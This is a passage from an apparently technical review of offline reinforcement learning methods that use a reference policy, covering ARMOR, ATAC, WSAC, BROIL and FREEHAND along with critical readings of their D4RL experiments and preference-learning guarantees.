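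If μ is the reference, C(π_ref) is 1, and for a comparison policy with C = 4 the bracket is 2 + 1 = 3. A reference with C = 400 raises the bracket to 22, and the learner needs about 54 times as many records for the same bound. If the data don't cover the reference at all, the coefficient can be infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Poor coverage of the reference can hurt the learned policy as well as the bound, as the five cells show. If the right end gives no reward, ARMOR does 0.1 worse than the policy that collected the data, and a million more journeys to the left won't change its choice.

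CPPO (constrained pessimistic policy optimization), from Uehara and Sun's *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), applies absolute pessimism to a set of models similar to ARMOR's. Its bound therefore depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. With μ as the reference, the two methods have almost the same guarantee up to constant factors, according to Bhardwaj and colleagues, so protecting existing practice weakens the guarantee very little. If the data don't cover the reference, the developer has to choose between two guarantees. CPPO competes with any policy the data cover but may do worse than the reference, while ARMOR does at least as well as the reference but may do worse than some policies the data cover.

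### The reference decides the goal

ARMOR improves on any reference where it can, but rerunning it with its latest output as the reference gives no further guaranteed gain. Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no policy has a positive guaranteed gain over ARMOR's output, or over the policies chosen by absolute pessimism or minimax regret.

No policy beats the choice of absolute pessimism under every model, because such a policy would have a higher worst case and absolute pessimism would have chosen it instead. The same argument holds if we subtract the value of a reference policy, or of the best policy for each model.

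Relative pessimism also keeps any reference policy that is optimal under even one model in the set, however optimistic that model is. In the three-action example, the policy it chooses depends on the reference, even though the data are the same. With the usual drug as the reference, relative pessimism switches to the better dose, c. With the unrelated drug, b, as the reference, it keeps b, because nothing beats b under M2. With c as the reference, it keeps c.

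Xie, Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the reference defines the learner's objective, so it is more than a setting to tune. That seems right. They add that relative pessimism includes absolute pessimism and minimax regret as special cases, since a developer can use either method's policy as the reference. This is true but of little practical help, because the developer would first have to solve that method's problem to get the policy.

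### Adding a safety constraint

Some references matter because they are safe as well as effective. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend ATAC to problems where each action has a cost as well as a reward, such as the cost of leaving a safe zone. Their algorithm, WSAC, trains one critic for rewards and another for costs. The reward critic makes the actor look worse than μ, and the cost critic makes it look more dangerous than μ. The actor maximises

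𝓛(π, f_r) − κ · max{ 0, 𝓛(π, f_c) },

where 𝓛 is ATAC's comparison with the recorded actions, f_r and f_c are the two critics, and κ sets how heavily extra danger counts. A policy that looks safer than μ earns no credit for it.

Wei and colleagues show that with unlimited data, critic classes that contain the true value functions and a policy class that contains μ, the solution earns at least as much reward as μ for any data-fit weight λ ≥ 0. If μ exceeds the cost limit by some amount (possibly zero), the solution exceeds it by at most 1/κ more. The reasoning resembles that behind Proposition 3 for ATAC. Copying μ scores zero, so the solution scores at least zero, and κ times its apparent extra cost can't exceed its apparent gain in reward. Because Wei and colleagues scale rewards so that this gain is at most 1, setting κ to 100 limits the extra cost to 0.01.

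WSAC also measures Bellman error differently from ATAC, which squares each error, so that noise in the next state adds to the measured error. WSAC averages the signed errors under many weightings of the data and takes the largest absolute average. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 and 10, the errors of +5 and −5 cancel. This removes the need for completeness, and the shortfall shrinks like N^(−1/2) instead of ATAC's N^(−1/3).

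The weightings bring back a coverage condition, because WSAC's guarantee applies to a reference policy only if the collection of weightings includes the ratio of the reference's visits to the data's. For μ this ratio is 1 everywhere, so μ always qualifies. The guarantee excludes any reference that visits state-action pairs missing from the data, so the abstract's claim to improve on an "arbitrary reference policy" is narrower than ARMOR's.

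In tests on four simulated control tasks, WSAC was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit on all four. Its reward results are less clear. On PointPush, ordinary imitation earned more reward than WSAC (0.13 against 0.07), and both stayed within the cost limit of 1 (0.67 for imitation and 0.52 for WSAC). Imitation only approximates μ, but this result is still surprising given a guarantee of reward at least as high as μ's.

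### When the reward is unknown

The records so far have included rewards, but in apprenticeship learning the learner sees only an expert at work and has to infer the reward or do without it. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety for a driver. The weights are unknown but non-negative, and they sum to one. The learner maximises its worst-case advantage over the expert across all possible weights. This is relative pessimism with the expert as the reference, although the term appeared only fifteen years later.

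Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the worst-case weights put all the weight on the feature where the learner does worst relative to the expert. The following numbers show how the objectives can differ.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Worst-case score | Worst-case gain over the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +0.05 |

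Relative pessimism picks A, and absolute pessimism picks B. Both beat the expert under any weights, which imitation can't do. Syed and Schapire's method also works without an expert. The objective then has no expert value to subtract, so it becomes absolute pessimism.

In their game, the learner uses the expert only as a benchmark, not as evidence about the weights. Even if the expert is a driver who always slows down near schools, the learner doesn't rule out a reward for speed alone.

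*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced BROIL, a method that uses demonstrations to infer a probability for each possible reward function and can also use the demonstrator as the reference policy. BROIL maximises a blend of a policy's average performance and its average over the worst part of that distribution. The user chooses the blend and how much counts as the worst part. If performance is the policy's own return, the result is a softened absolute pessimism; if it is that return minus the demonstrator's, the result is a softened relative pessimism.

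How much the worst case is softened can matter more than the choice between the absolute and relative forms. Suppose the demonstrations leave a 10% chance that only speed matters and a 90% chance that only safety does, and the user counts only the worst-case part of the blend. If that part is the worst tenth of the distribution, the absolute form scores A at 0.50 and B at 0.65 and picks B, while the relative form picks A, as in the table. If it is the worst half, the absolute form scores A at 0.66 and B at 0.65, and both forms pick A. The two forms disagreed because of one unlikely hypothesis, the kind that Savage complained about in minimax rules.

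Human comparisons between responses also leave the reward unknown, and there a distribution of responses can take the expert's place.

### Is matching a weak reference worth anything?

If the reference cures 20% of patients, a guarantee to match it gives a hospital little reason to adopt the method.

Experiments by Laroche and colleagues give this objection some support. On randomly generated problems with 50 states, they built baselines at different points between the performance of a random policy and that of the best one. With baselines 10% of the way up this range, planning in the estimated model did better than SPIBB on small datasets and was safe, because almost any sensible change was an improvement. SPIBB was too cautious and caught up only with more data. With baselines 90% of the way up, SPIBB was the only method that stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. So protecting the baseline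 is most valuable when the baseline is already good.

Relative pessimism can still improve on a poor reference. By ARMOR's Theorem 2, the learned policy also approaches the best policy that the data cover, provided that the data cover the reference too. Suppose the reference in the five cells always goes left, for a reward of 0.1, and the data come from someone who tried both directions. Because the data include the reward of 1 at the right end, the uncertainty set no longer contains a model in which going right is worthless. The learner therefore goes right and gets 0.9 more than the reference.

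This reply depends on the radius, whereas the guarantee against the reference holds at any radius above the threshold. In the proof of Theorem 2, the error grows roughly with the square root of the radius α, so a radius 100 times too large makes the bound at most about ten times worse. Enough additional data can make up for this loss, but with a small dataset it may be large enough to leave the learner at the reference.

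The reply fails if the reference is both poor and uncovered. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better radius will help. A developer who doubts an uncovered policy would do better to use an imitation of μ as the reference, as Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest when no reference is available.

### A reference outside the policy class

The improvement proof assumes that the policy class Π contains the reference, but a written guideline with many exceptions, or a controller that engineers have tuned for years, may be too complex for the learner's neural network to reproduce.

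Bhardwaj and colleagues sketch the case where Π doesn't contain the reference but does contain a close substitute. The learned policy can then fall short of the reference by at most an error that depends on how close the substitute is. This error can build up over time. If the substitute takes a different action 1% of the time and a wrong action can reduce the return by up to V, the bound on the loss is 0.01·V/(1−γ). That is a tenth of V when γ is 0.9, and the whole of V when γ is 0.99. Most wrong actions lose far less than V, but a single wrong turn of a steering wheel might lose close to that much.

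For numerical actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, the practical version of ARMOR avoids the problem by learning a correction that it adds to the reference's action. A correction of zero reproduces the reference exactly, however complicated the reference is. The agent then has to run the reference at deployment too, and the method doesn't carry over directly to a choice between drugs, because a drug isn't a number that a correction can be added to.

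The learner scores each policy by its worst-case improvement over the reference, and this score provides another safeguard. A policy that scores zero or more has the usual guarantee even if Π doesn't contain the reference. If every policy in Π scores below zero, the developer can keep using the reference.

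## What do the offline reinforcement learning experiments show?

Petrik and colleagues ran the earliest experiments on the relative objective alongside their theory, using two small simulated problems. The first models customers using a website. Its 36 states form a grid, with 12 columns for the stages of a visit and 3 rows for features such as customer satisfaction, and the four actions try to move the customer around this grid. The reward depends only on the column and ranges from −3 to 5. The baseline is the policy that would be best if the rows didn't matter, and the data come from a policy that chose actions at random.

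They compared four methods:

- planning in the estimated model as if it were exact;
- planning in the same model after subtracting a penalty for model error from each reward;
- absolute pessimism, followed by the check that keeps the baseline unless the new policy's floor is above the baseline's ceiling;
- their approximate version of relative pessimism, which treats the baseline's transitions as known.

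Over 40 runs, the approximate relative method was reliably safe, and its lead over the other methods was largest when there were few samples. Planning in the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The paper plots the gains as curves but doesn't give numbers for them in the text.

The second problem is trading energy with a battery. The physics of charging is known, but prices move unpredictably among ten levels. The baseline comes from a simplified model with only three price levels. The relative method did best in most cases too, although the averages cover only five runs.

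These experiments show that the check hurts performance, but they don't test the subtraction, so they support relative pessimism less directly than they seem to. As shown earlier, the subtraction changes nothing once the baseline's transitions are treated as known, so the best-performing method is absolute pessimism over a smaller uncertainty set, without the check. By the paper's error formula, at 95% confidence, an action in the grid needs 17 observations in a state before the full uncertainty set rules out any transition probabilities. With few samples, the method with the check probably returned the baseline most of the time.

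### ATAC with and without the relative term

Cheng and colleagues provide a closer test with ATAC₀, a second version of their algorithm that has the same networks, learning rates and Bellman loss as ATAC. The two differ only in the critic's loss, where ATAC₀ uses the value at the start state, f(s₀, π), instead of the comparison with the recorded actions. ATAC₀ is in effect a deep learning version of PSPI, which nobody had tested before.

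They ran both on D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for simulated robots. Twelve of the datasets they used involve three running robots (hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah), and the other twelve involve a robotic hand that handles a pen, hammer, door or ball. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "medium-replay" data from the policies that existed during its training, and "medium-expert" data from both medium and expert policies.

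For each dataset and each λ between 0 and 256, they trained ten agents with different random seeds. They then chose λ separately for each method by running the policies in the simulator. The table shows median scores on nine of the datasets for the final policy and for the best of nine policies saved during training.

| Dataset | Behavior policy | ATAC, final | ATAC₀, final | ATAC, best saved | ATAC₀, best saved |
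|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 102.8 | 103.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 14.9 | 102.5 | 102.1 | 102.8 | 102.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 | 112.6 | 83.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.6 | 53.3 | 36.8 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 | 41.6 |
| door-expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 | 105.5 | 103.6 |
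| pen-human | 207.8 | 53.1 | 61.7 | 79.3 | 106.1 |
| pen-cloned | 107.7 | 43.7 | 68.9 | 73.9 | 104.9 |

ATAC's final policy has a higher median score than ATAC₀'s on 17 of the 24 datasets, a lower one on five, and the same on two. The paper's text says that ATAC₀ does worse except on pen-human, door-human and pen-cloned, but its table also shows ATAC₀ ahead by less than a point on hopper-random and by about nine points on hopper-medium. The hopper-medium lead is larger than ATAC₀'s lead on two of the three datasets the text names.

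Some of these leads are smaller than the variation between runs. On pen-cloned, the middle half of ATAC's runs scored between about 16 and 68, and the middle half of ATAC₀'s between about 20 and 85. But on hopper-medium-expert, the middle half of ATAC's runs fell within one point of each other, far above ATAC₀'s range of about 30 to 62.

How often each method does worse than the behavior policy is more relevant to a safety guarantee. Excluding the human and cloned datasets, where both methods fail, the median score of ATAC₀'s final policy is below the behavior policy's score on six of 16 datasets. On door-expert, it is less than half the behavior policy's score. ATAC's median is below on two datasets, by about one and two points. The difference is substantial, especially since each method's λ was tuned in the simulator. It would presumably be larger if a developer had to guess λ.

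Part of ATAC's advantage is stability. On door-expert, ATAC₀ found a policy that scored 103.6 during training but ended with one that scored 48.3. If we compare the best saved policies instead of the final ones, the gaps on the four expert datasets for the robotic hand shrink from 25–51 points to 2–10. The gaps on hopper-medium-expert and halfcheetah-medium-expert remain large, so instability alone doesn't explain them.

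On halfcheetah, ATAC₀ seems to have learned almost nothing from the rewards. For both halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert, its best final policy came from setting λ to zero, where the critic doesn't use the rewards. Its scores of 36.8 and 39.7 are close to behavior cloning's 36.1 and 35.8. Training starts with behavior cloning, and apparently no positive λ produced a final policy better than that starting point.

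### Comparisons with other algorithms

Cheng and colleagues also compared ATAC with other offline algorithms, and it usually matched or beat them. On walker2d-medium-replay, for example, it scored 92.5, while the best of the others scored 73.9. On halfcheetah-random it scored only 3.9, against 35.4 for CQL, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate that was too low for that dataset.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the one with ATAC₀, because the other algorithms' scores come from their own papers. D4RL has had several versions, and some of those papers don't specify which one was used. The version can affect the score more than the algorithm does. On an older version of walker2d-medium-replay, ATAC's final policy scored 21.8, lower than the 32.6 listed for CQL.

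### How wide is the safe range of λ?

Cheng and colleagues tested robust policy improvement by varying λ for ATAC and absolute pessimism on the hopper datasets. On medium-expert data, ATAC beat the behavior policy for λ from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. Results were similar on the other datasets, except the human and cloned ones. ATAC also did worse than the behavior policy when λ was very large.

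The paper attributes the decline at large λ to statistical error, which should eventually dominate according to its finite-sample bound. That is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out other causes. For example, the practical Bellman loss lacks the noise correction, and this flaw matters more as λ grows.

The plots show the best saved policy for each λ, which makes the safe range look wider than it would be for someone deploying the final policy. Finding the best of nine policies requires running all nine, and some may be harmful. The results look worse in a table that pools the policies from all values of λ, all seeds and all stages of training after the initial imitation, and compares their returns with the behavior policy's. On hopper-medium-expert, the dataset with the most striking plot, the median policy's return was about 10% lower than the behavior policy's.

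The median is below the behavior policy on five of the 16 datasets outside the human and cloned groups. Cheng and colleagues write that on datasets where most policies aren't better than the behavior policy, more than 60% of policies come within 80% of its performance. Their table contradicts this for hammer-expert, where the median policy earned about 60% less than the behavior policy. The averages also don't show that about three in ten of the pooled policies earned almost nothing on hopper-medium-replay and walker2d-medium-replay, where the tuned scores are excellent.

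The test is harsh because the pool includes half-trained policies and values of λ that nobody would deploy. But its results matter for the suggestion that developers start at λ = 0 and raise λ until performance drops. That advice seems reasonable if each step is small and training has settled before each trial. It would be risky to take the plots as evidence that any policy from the middle of the range is safe.

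### Human demonstrations

ATAC didn't improve on the behavior policy on any of the eight human and cloned datasets, whatever the value of λ. The human datasets contain human demonstrations, and the cloned datasets mix demonstrations with data from a policy that imitates them. The gaps were large. On relocate-human, for example, where the hand has to move a ball, the demonstrators scored 86.1 and ATAC scored 0.1. None of the other offline algorithms in the comparison beat the behavior policy on these datasets either.

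Cheng and colleagues suspect that the behavior policy is outside ATAC's policy class. A person's next movement may depend on what they did a few seconds ago, but ATAC's policy uses only the current state and samples its action from a Gaussian distribution. If the behavior policy is outside the class, the improvement proof does not apply.

The other scores fit this explanation. Behavior cloning, which has no critic, scored only 34.4 on pen-human, so imitation itself was failing. All three exceptions named in the paper's text are also in this group, where relative pessimism loses its theoretical advantage. However, too few demonstrations would produce the same pattern, and the experiments don't separate the two causes. This is probably the most important negative result for a hospital or factory where people currently make the decisions.

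### ARMOR and references that did not collect the data

Bhardwaj and colleagues first ran ARMOR as an ordinary offline algorithm, using an imitation of the behavior policy as its reference. The table shows ARMOR's final scores on the running robots, averaged over four seeds, alongside the scores of ATAC and RAMBO. RAMBO also trains an adversarial model of the world but uses absolute pessimism.

| Dataset | ARMOR | ATAC | RAMBO |
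|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 101.4 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| walker2d-medium | 90.7 | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 54.2 | 53.3 | 77.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 97.1 | 102.5 | 96.6 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 85.6 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 50.5 | 48.0 | 68.9 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 103.4 | 111.9 | 83.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 112.2 | 114.2 | 68.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 94.8 | 93.7 |

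ARMOR and ATAC average about 88 each, so learning a model of the world brought no overall gain when the behavior policy was the reference. RAMBO averages about 84. It is well ahead on two halfcheetah datasets, perhaps because it used much more computation, and well behind on two of the medium-expert datasets. RAMBO also uses several models, while ARMOR uses one. The scores aren't enough to tell how much of any difference comes from the objective.

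ARMOR was designed for reference policies that didn't collect the data, and a second experiment tested it with such references on 14 datasets. Six were the medium and medium-replay datasets for the running robots, and eight were the human and cloned datasets for the hand. Each reference was trained to imitate an expert, using separate expert data, so it often took actions that the learner's dataset didn't contain. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied the data-fit weight and kept the other settings fixed.

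In the reported experiments, ARMOR was no worse than the reference on all 14 datasets and clearly better on five. On 12 of the 14, the reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned without it. This gap was largest on the hammer, door and relocate tasks, where ARMOR scored between about 0 and 6 without the expert reference. With the reference, ARMOR did better than it on some of these tasks. Most of that performance came from the reference, but it's encouraging that ARMOR kept it despite training on poor data.

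"No worse" is a lenient standard here because it only means that the confidence intervals overlap. A noisy method has wide intervals, so it can meet this standard even if its average is lower. The policy's design may also have helped ARMOR match the reference. ARMOR learned a correction to the reference's action, so a learner that changed little would match the reference under almost any objective. Running absolute pessimism with the same kind of correction would show how much the relative objective contributes.

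The sweep also suggests that the adversary was strong enough on these datasets for the guarantee to hold. But it doesn't provide a way to tell, before deployment, whether the adversary will be strong enough on another dataset, and Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that neural networks make the worst model hard to find. They add that the algorithm is robust only to the choice of pessimism setting, and its other settings still need tuning.

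### Good policies from wrong rewards

All of these experiments treat doing better than the behavior policy as a sign that the agent has learned from the rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by replacing the rewards in the data. One version of each dataset had zero reward everywhere, another had random rewards between 0 and 1, and a third had the true rewards with their signs reversed.

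On hopper, where the robot should move forward quickly without falling, ATAC often did much better than the behavior policy when trained on any of the three false rewards. In some cases it did better than when trained on the true rewards. The robot also stayed upright for longer, although none of the false rewards encouraged that.

Li and colleagues attribute this to a property of pessimism combined with a property of the data. Suppose that every recorded reward is zero, possible rewards lie between −1 and 1, and γ is 0.9. A policy that always stays in situations the data cover has a value of 0 under every hypothesis. A policy whose next move leads to a situation with no further records could receive −1 at every step from then on, so its worst-case value is −9. Absolute pessimism therefore favours the policy that stays within the data, even though the rewards contain no information.

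In the hopper data, recording stops when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are mostly of robots that moved well. A policy that stays within the data avoids falling, and a robot that doesn't fall tends to score well. Plain imitation doesn't produce this effect, because it also copies the actions that led to falls.

Agents can do well with wrong rewards under either relative or absolute pessimism. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. They used five algorithms, including ATAC, which uses relative pessimism, and PSPI, which uses absolute pessimism. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI both did well on hopper-random, hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, where longer episodes had higher returns. Both also did well on the expert datasets, where staying within the data means acting like an expert.

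The robot-arm tasks have a similar bias, because failed attempts time out after 500 steps while successful ones end at the goal. With wrong rewards, ATAC and PSPI generally had success rates similar to or higher than behavior cloning's, even though they had to reach goals that were not in the data.

The effect largely disappeared in two kinds of data. The medium-replay datasets for hopper and walker2d come from many policies, so there are many ways to stay within the data, and some of them score poorly. In the halfcheetah datasets, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so episode length doesn't indicate quality. There, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the behavior policy or a policy trained to imitate it.

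This affects how strongly ATAC's results show that it learned from rewards. Its scores of 102.5 on hopper-medium-replay and 92.5 on walker2d-medium-replay are good evidence, since wrong rewards generally led to worse policies on those datasets. But ATAC₀ scored almost as high on both, at 102.1 and 89.8. The strongest evidence for the relative form comes from halfcheetah-medium-expert, where ATAC beat ATAC₀ by 55 points and wrong rewards also hurt performance.

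ATAC's wide safe range on hopper-medium-expert is harder to interpret. When λ is small, the rewards have little effect on the critic, and this dataset has the bias that lets an agent do well without them. At the low end of the range, ATAC may have beaten the behavior policy partly by keeping the robot upright. That would still be an improvement on the hopper task, but it might not carry over to a task where episodes don't end at failure.

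Li and colleagues caution that the bias in the data can also work against the developer. Suppose a hospital's records stop when a patient recovers and goes home, and the data don't mark this as a success. The longest records would then belong to patients who stayed ill, and a strongly pessimistic agent might favour treatments that keep patients in the hospital.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train each algorithm on wrong rewards and report the results. They suggest computing an index by dividing the best achievable return by the amount by which the worst wrong-reward agent falls short of it. If the best return is 100, the index is 5 when that agent gets 80 and 1.25 when it gets 20. A high index means a good score on the dataset is little evidence that an algorithm has learned from rewards. For hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, the index with ATAC is infinite.

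### What these comparisons leave mixed together

None of these experiments isolates the effect of subtracting the reference's value. The comparison between ATAC and ATAC₀ comes closest, but ATAC applies pessimism at every recorded state, while ATAC₀ applies it only at the start state. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so a change in value 500 steps into an episode changes the start state's value by less than 1% of that amount, and ATAC₀'s objective does little to make its critic pessimistic that late.

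ATAC's lead could thus come from comparing the policy with the data, from being pessimistic throughout the episode, or from both. A third version of the critic, which lowers f(s, π) at every recorded state but doesn't subtract f(s, a), would help separate these explanations.

The λ sweeps used only the true rewards, so they don't show how much of ATAC's safe range depends on learning from rewards. Repeating the hopper sweep with rewards set to zero would show this. Repeating it with a tenth of the records would test whether the upper end of the range falls as the theory predicts.

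## Why does learning from preferences need a reference term?

Nearly all the methods so far learned from records that contained rewards. Human comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so if a reward function fits them, the same function with 10 added everywhere fits them equally well. For language models, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted preference.

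An unknown constant in a single estimated reward is harmless because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. Unknown constants become a problem when a method takes the minimum over several reward functions, each with its own constant.

### Shifting one model

In the three-action table from earlier, absolute pessimism chose b and relative pessimism chose c. Suppose the data are now comparisons, and annotators compared only the reference action with c. Both models put c ahead of the reference action by 1, so both predict that annotators will choose c 73% of the time. The models differ on b, which no annotator saw.

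Now add 10 to every reward in M2. The predictions stay the same, but the table changes.

| Action | Value under M1 | Value under M2, plus 10 | Worst-case value | Worst-case improvement over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| b | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| c | 6 | 12 | 6 | +1 |

Absolute pessimism switches from b to c, even though there is no new information about either action. Any shift above 0.5 causes this switch. Relative pessimism stays with c, and its scores don't change, because the 10 appears in both the action's value and the reference's value and cancels.

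A large shift also removes the caution from absolute pessimism. One model then gives lower values than the other for every action, so the minimum always comes from that model, and the method picks the action that model values most. If we add 10 to M2's values, the method uses only M1, and if we subtract 10 from them, it uses only M2.

For a language model, the constants cancel only if the reference answers the same prompts as the policy. If a developer measured the policy on medical prompts and the reference on coding prompts, the two sets of constants would differ and the subtraction wouldn't remove them.

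### Every convention is a reference

If the class of reward functions allows shifts by any constant, absolute pessimism can't distinguish between policies. The adversary can take any reward function that fits the comparisons and subtract an arbitrarily large constant without changing the fit, so the worst-case value of every policy is minus infinity. The penalty form has the same problem at every data-fit weight λ, because a shift doesn't change the fit and so adds no penalty.

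Developers can prevent this by bounding the rewards or fixing a zero point. The worst case is then finite, but it depends on the convention they choose. For example, if rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum, the adversary can lower a reward function until its worst action has a reward of zero. The next table applies four conventions to M1 and M2 and gives each action's worst-case value.

| Action with zero reward | Reference | b | c | Choice |
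|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst action in each model | 0 | 0 | 1 | c |
| The best action in each model | −1.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | c |
| b | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | b |
| The reference | 0 | −2.5 | 1 | c |

Each row measures improvement over some baseline. Setting the best action's value to zero gives minimax regret, and setting the reference's value to zero gives relative pessimism. So a developer using comparison data always chooses a reference point, even if only implicitly.

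An implicit reference can let an irrelevant action change the choice. Suppose we add a nonsense action that scores −20 under M1 and −1 under M2. Under the first convention, this action becomes the zero point in both models, and the worst-case values become 2 for the reference, 3.5 for b and 3 for c. The choice switches from c to b because of an action that nobody would take. A language model can always produce nonsense responses, so setting the zero point by the worst response seems a poor choice.

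### FREEHAND

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) presents FREEHAND, a method with an explicit reference. Each record contains two trajectories, τ₀ and τ₁, drawn from distributions μ₀ and μ₁, and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, such as a full course of treatment or a full response. The reward is a function of the whole trajectory, so it can depend on features that no single step has, such as whether a text is coherent.

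In its basic version, FREEHAND assumes that the transitions are known, as they are for language models. It has three steps:

1. Find the reward function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within α of r̂'s. This is the uncertainty set 𝓡.
3. Choose the policy that solves

max over π of min over r ∈ 𝓡 of [ J_r(π) − E_ref[ r(τ) ] ],

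where J_r(π) is the policy's value under r, and E_ref averages over trajectories from a reference distribution μ_ref. This can be any known distribution, but Zhan and colleagues recommend μ₁. They include the subtraction because the set limits the uncertainty about differences between rewards and not about the reward of a single trajectory.

Coverage also has to be about differences. For a hypothesis r and the true reward r*, define the error on a pair of trajectories as

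Δ_r(τ, τ′) = [ r*(τ) − r*(τ′) ] − [ r(τ) − r(τ′) ].

The coverage coefficient C for a target policy is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

(average Δ_r with τ from the target and τ′ from the reference) / √(average Δ_r² on the data's pairs),

or zero if that is negative. The numerator is the amount by which r understates the target's lead over the reference. The denominator is r's typical error on the kinds of pairs that annotators saw. A large C means that a hypothesis can look accurate on the data and still be badly wrong about the target.

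In the three-action example, if M2 is true, M1 understates b's lead over the reference by 4. Suppose 1% of comparisons compare b with the reference and the rest compare c with it. M1's typical error on the data is then √(0.01 × 16) = 0.4, so b's coefficient is 4/0.4 = 10. The coefficient falls to 2 if b appears in a quarter of comparisons and becomes infinite if b appears in none.

Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward function is in the class, that rewards are bounded, and that annotators choose according to a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. With a suitable α and a probability of at least 1 − δ,

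J(π_tar) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · C · κ · √( log(𝓝/δ) / N ).

Here π_tar is the target, N is the number of comparisons and 𝓝 measures the size of the reward class, roughly by counting the reward functions that make noticeably different predictions. Because b's coefficient is 10, matching b to a given accuracy takes 100 times as many comparisons as it would with a coefficient of 1.

The factor κ reflects how little people's choices reveal about the size of large reward differences. If one response wins 99.9% of the time, telling whether its reward is higher by 7 or by 8 takes many comparisons. Under Bradley–Terry, κ is about 5 when rewards range from 0 to 1, about 150 for 0 to 5, and about 22,000 for 0 to 10. The required number of comparisons grows with κ², which makes the bound very loose for wide reward ranges.

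When the target is the reference itself, both trajectories in the numerator come from the same distribution. The average error is then zero for every r, so C is zero and the theorem becomes

J(μ_ref) ≤ J(π̂).

The learned policy is no worse than the reference, with no error term, even when coverage is poor and κ is large. In practice, the learner may have to estimate the reference's average reward from the recorded trajectories, which Zhan and colleagues note adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/N). With N = 10,000 comparisons and δ = 5%, that is about 2% of the reward range, before constant factors.

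Solving step 3 exactly is hard in general. Zhan and colleagues therefore sketch, but don't test, a penalty version in which the reward model learns to fit the comparisons while giving higher rewards to reference trajectories and lower rewards to the current policy's.

### Is the resemblance to ATAC superficial?

ATAC also subtracts the value of a reference policy, but Zhan and colleagues call its similarity to FREEHAND "superficial". Cheng and colleagues use the subtraction in ATAC to get robust policy improvement, whereas FREEHAND needs it because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

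ATAC and FREEHAND use a reference for different reasons. An offline learner with recorded rewards can get a meaningful answer from absolute pessimism, so the relative form is optional for ATAC, while FREEHAND needs it because it learns from preferences. But the guarantee depends only on the objective, and J(μ_ref) ≤ J(π̂) has the same short proof as the earlier improvement guarantee. Zhan and colleagues rely on this result when they recommend μ₀ or μ₁ as the reference, since it ensures that the policy is at least as good as the data. With known transitions, FREEHAND behaves the same way as relative pessimism.

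Which reference the developer should choose depends on its purpose. Any fixed response to each prompt, even a blank one, is enough to remove an unknown constant. But a blank reference only guarantees that the learner does no worse than a blank response, which is of little use. If the reference must also ensure that the learner does no worse than existing practice, it has to be existing practice or something at least as good.

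The difference also shows in FREEHAND's second version, which learns the transitions from the data. The adversary now picks a reward function r and a transition model P, and the policy's score is the smallest value of

J_{r,P}(π) − E_ref[ r(τ) ].

The reference term still cancels the constants, but because it doesn't depend on the transition model P, the score no longer evaluates both policies under the same model. Suppose the rewards are known, and the reference policy truly earns 5 but would earn 4 under the worst transition model in the set. Its score is then 4 − 5 = −1. An alternative that earns 4.5 under every model scores 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so it is chosen even though it is worse than the reference.

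Theorem 4, which covers this version, has an extra error term for the transitions. That term doesn't vanish when the target is the reference. If the reference is μ₁, the extra term shrinks like 1/√N, so the shortfall is small with enough data. ARMOR avoids the shortfall by simulating both policies in the same model. FREEHAND could do the same by replacing the second term with J_{r,P}(π_ref), which would cancel the constants and restore the guarantee. The problem doesn't arise for language models, because their transitions are known.

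### Gaps that a reference can't fill

Comparisons of whole trajectories can leave more than a constant in the reward undetermined. Zhan and colleagues prove this with an example that can be restated in medical terms. Patients receive drug A or drug B at each of two stages. Everyone in the data received one of each, some starting with A and the others with B. Under one hypothesis, each dose of A is worth 1 and each dose of B is worth 0. Under the other, these values are swapped.

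Every recorded course of treatment has a total value of 1 under both hypotheses, so annotators would split evenly, and no number of comparisons would show which drug works. But giving A twice is worth 2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. If the records had included a reward after each stage, one patient's record would have been enough to tell which drug works.

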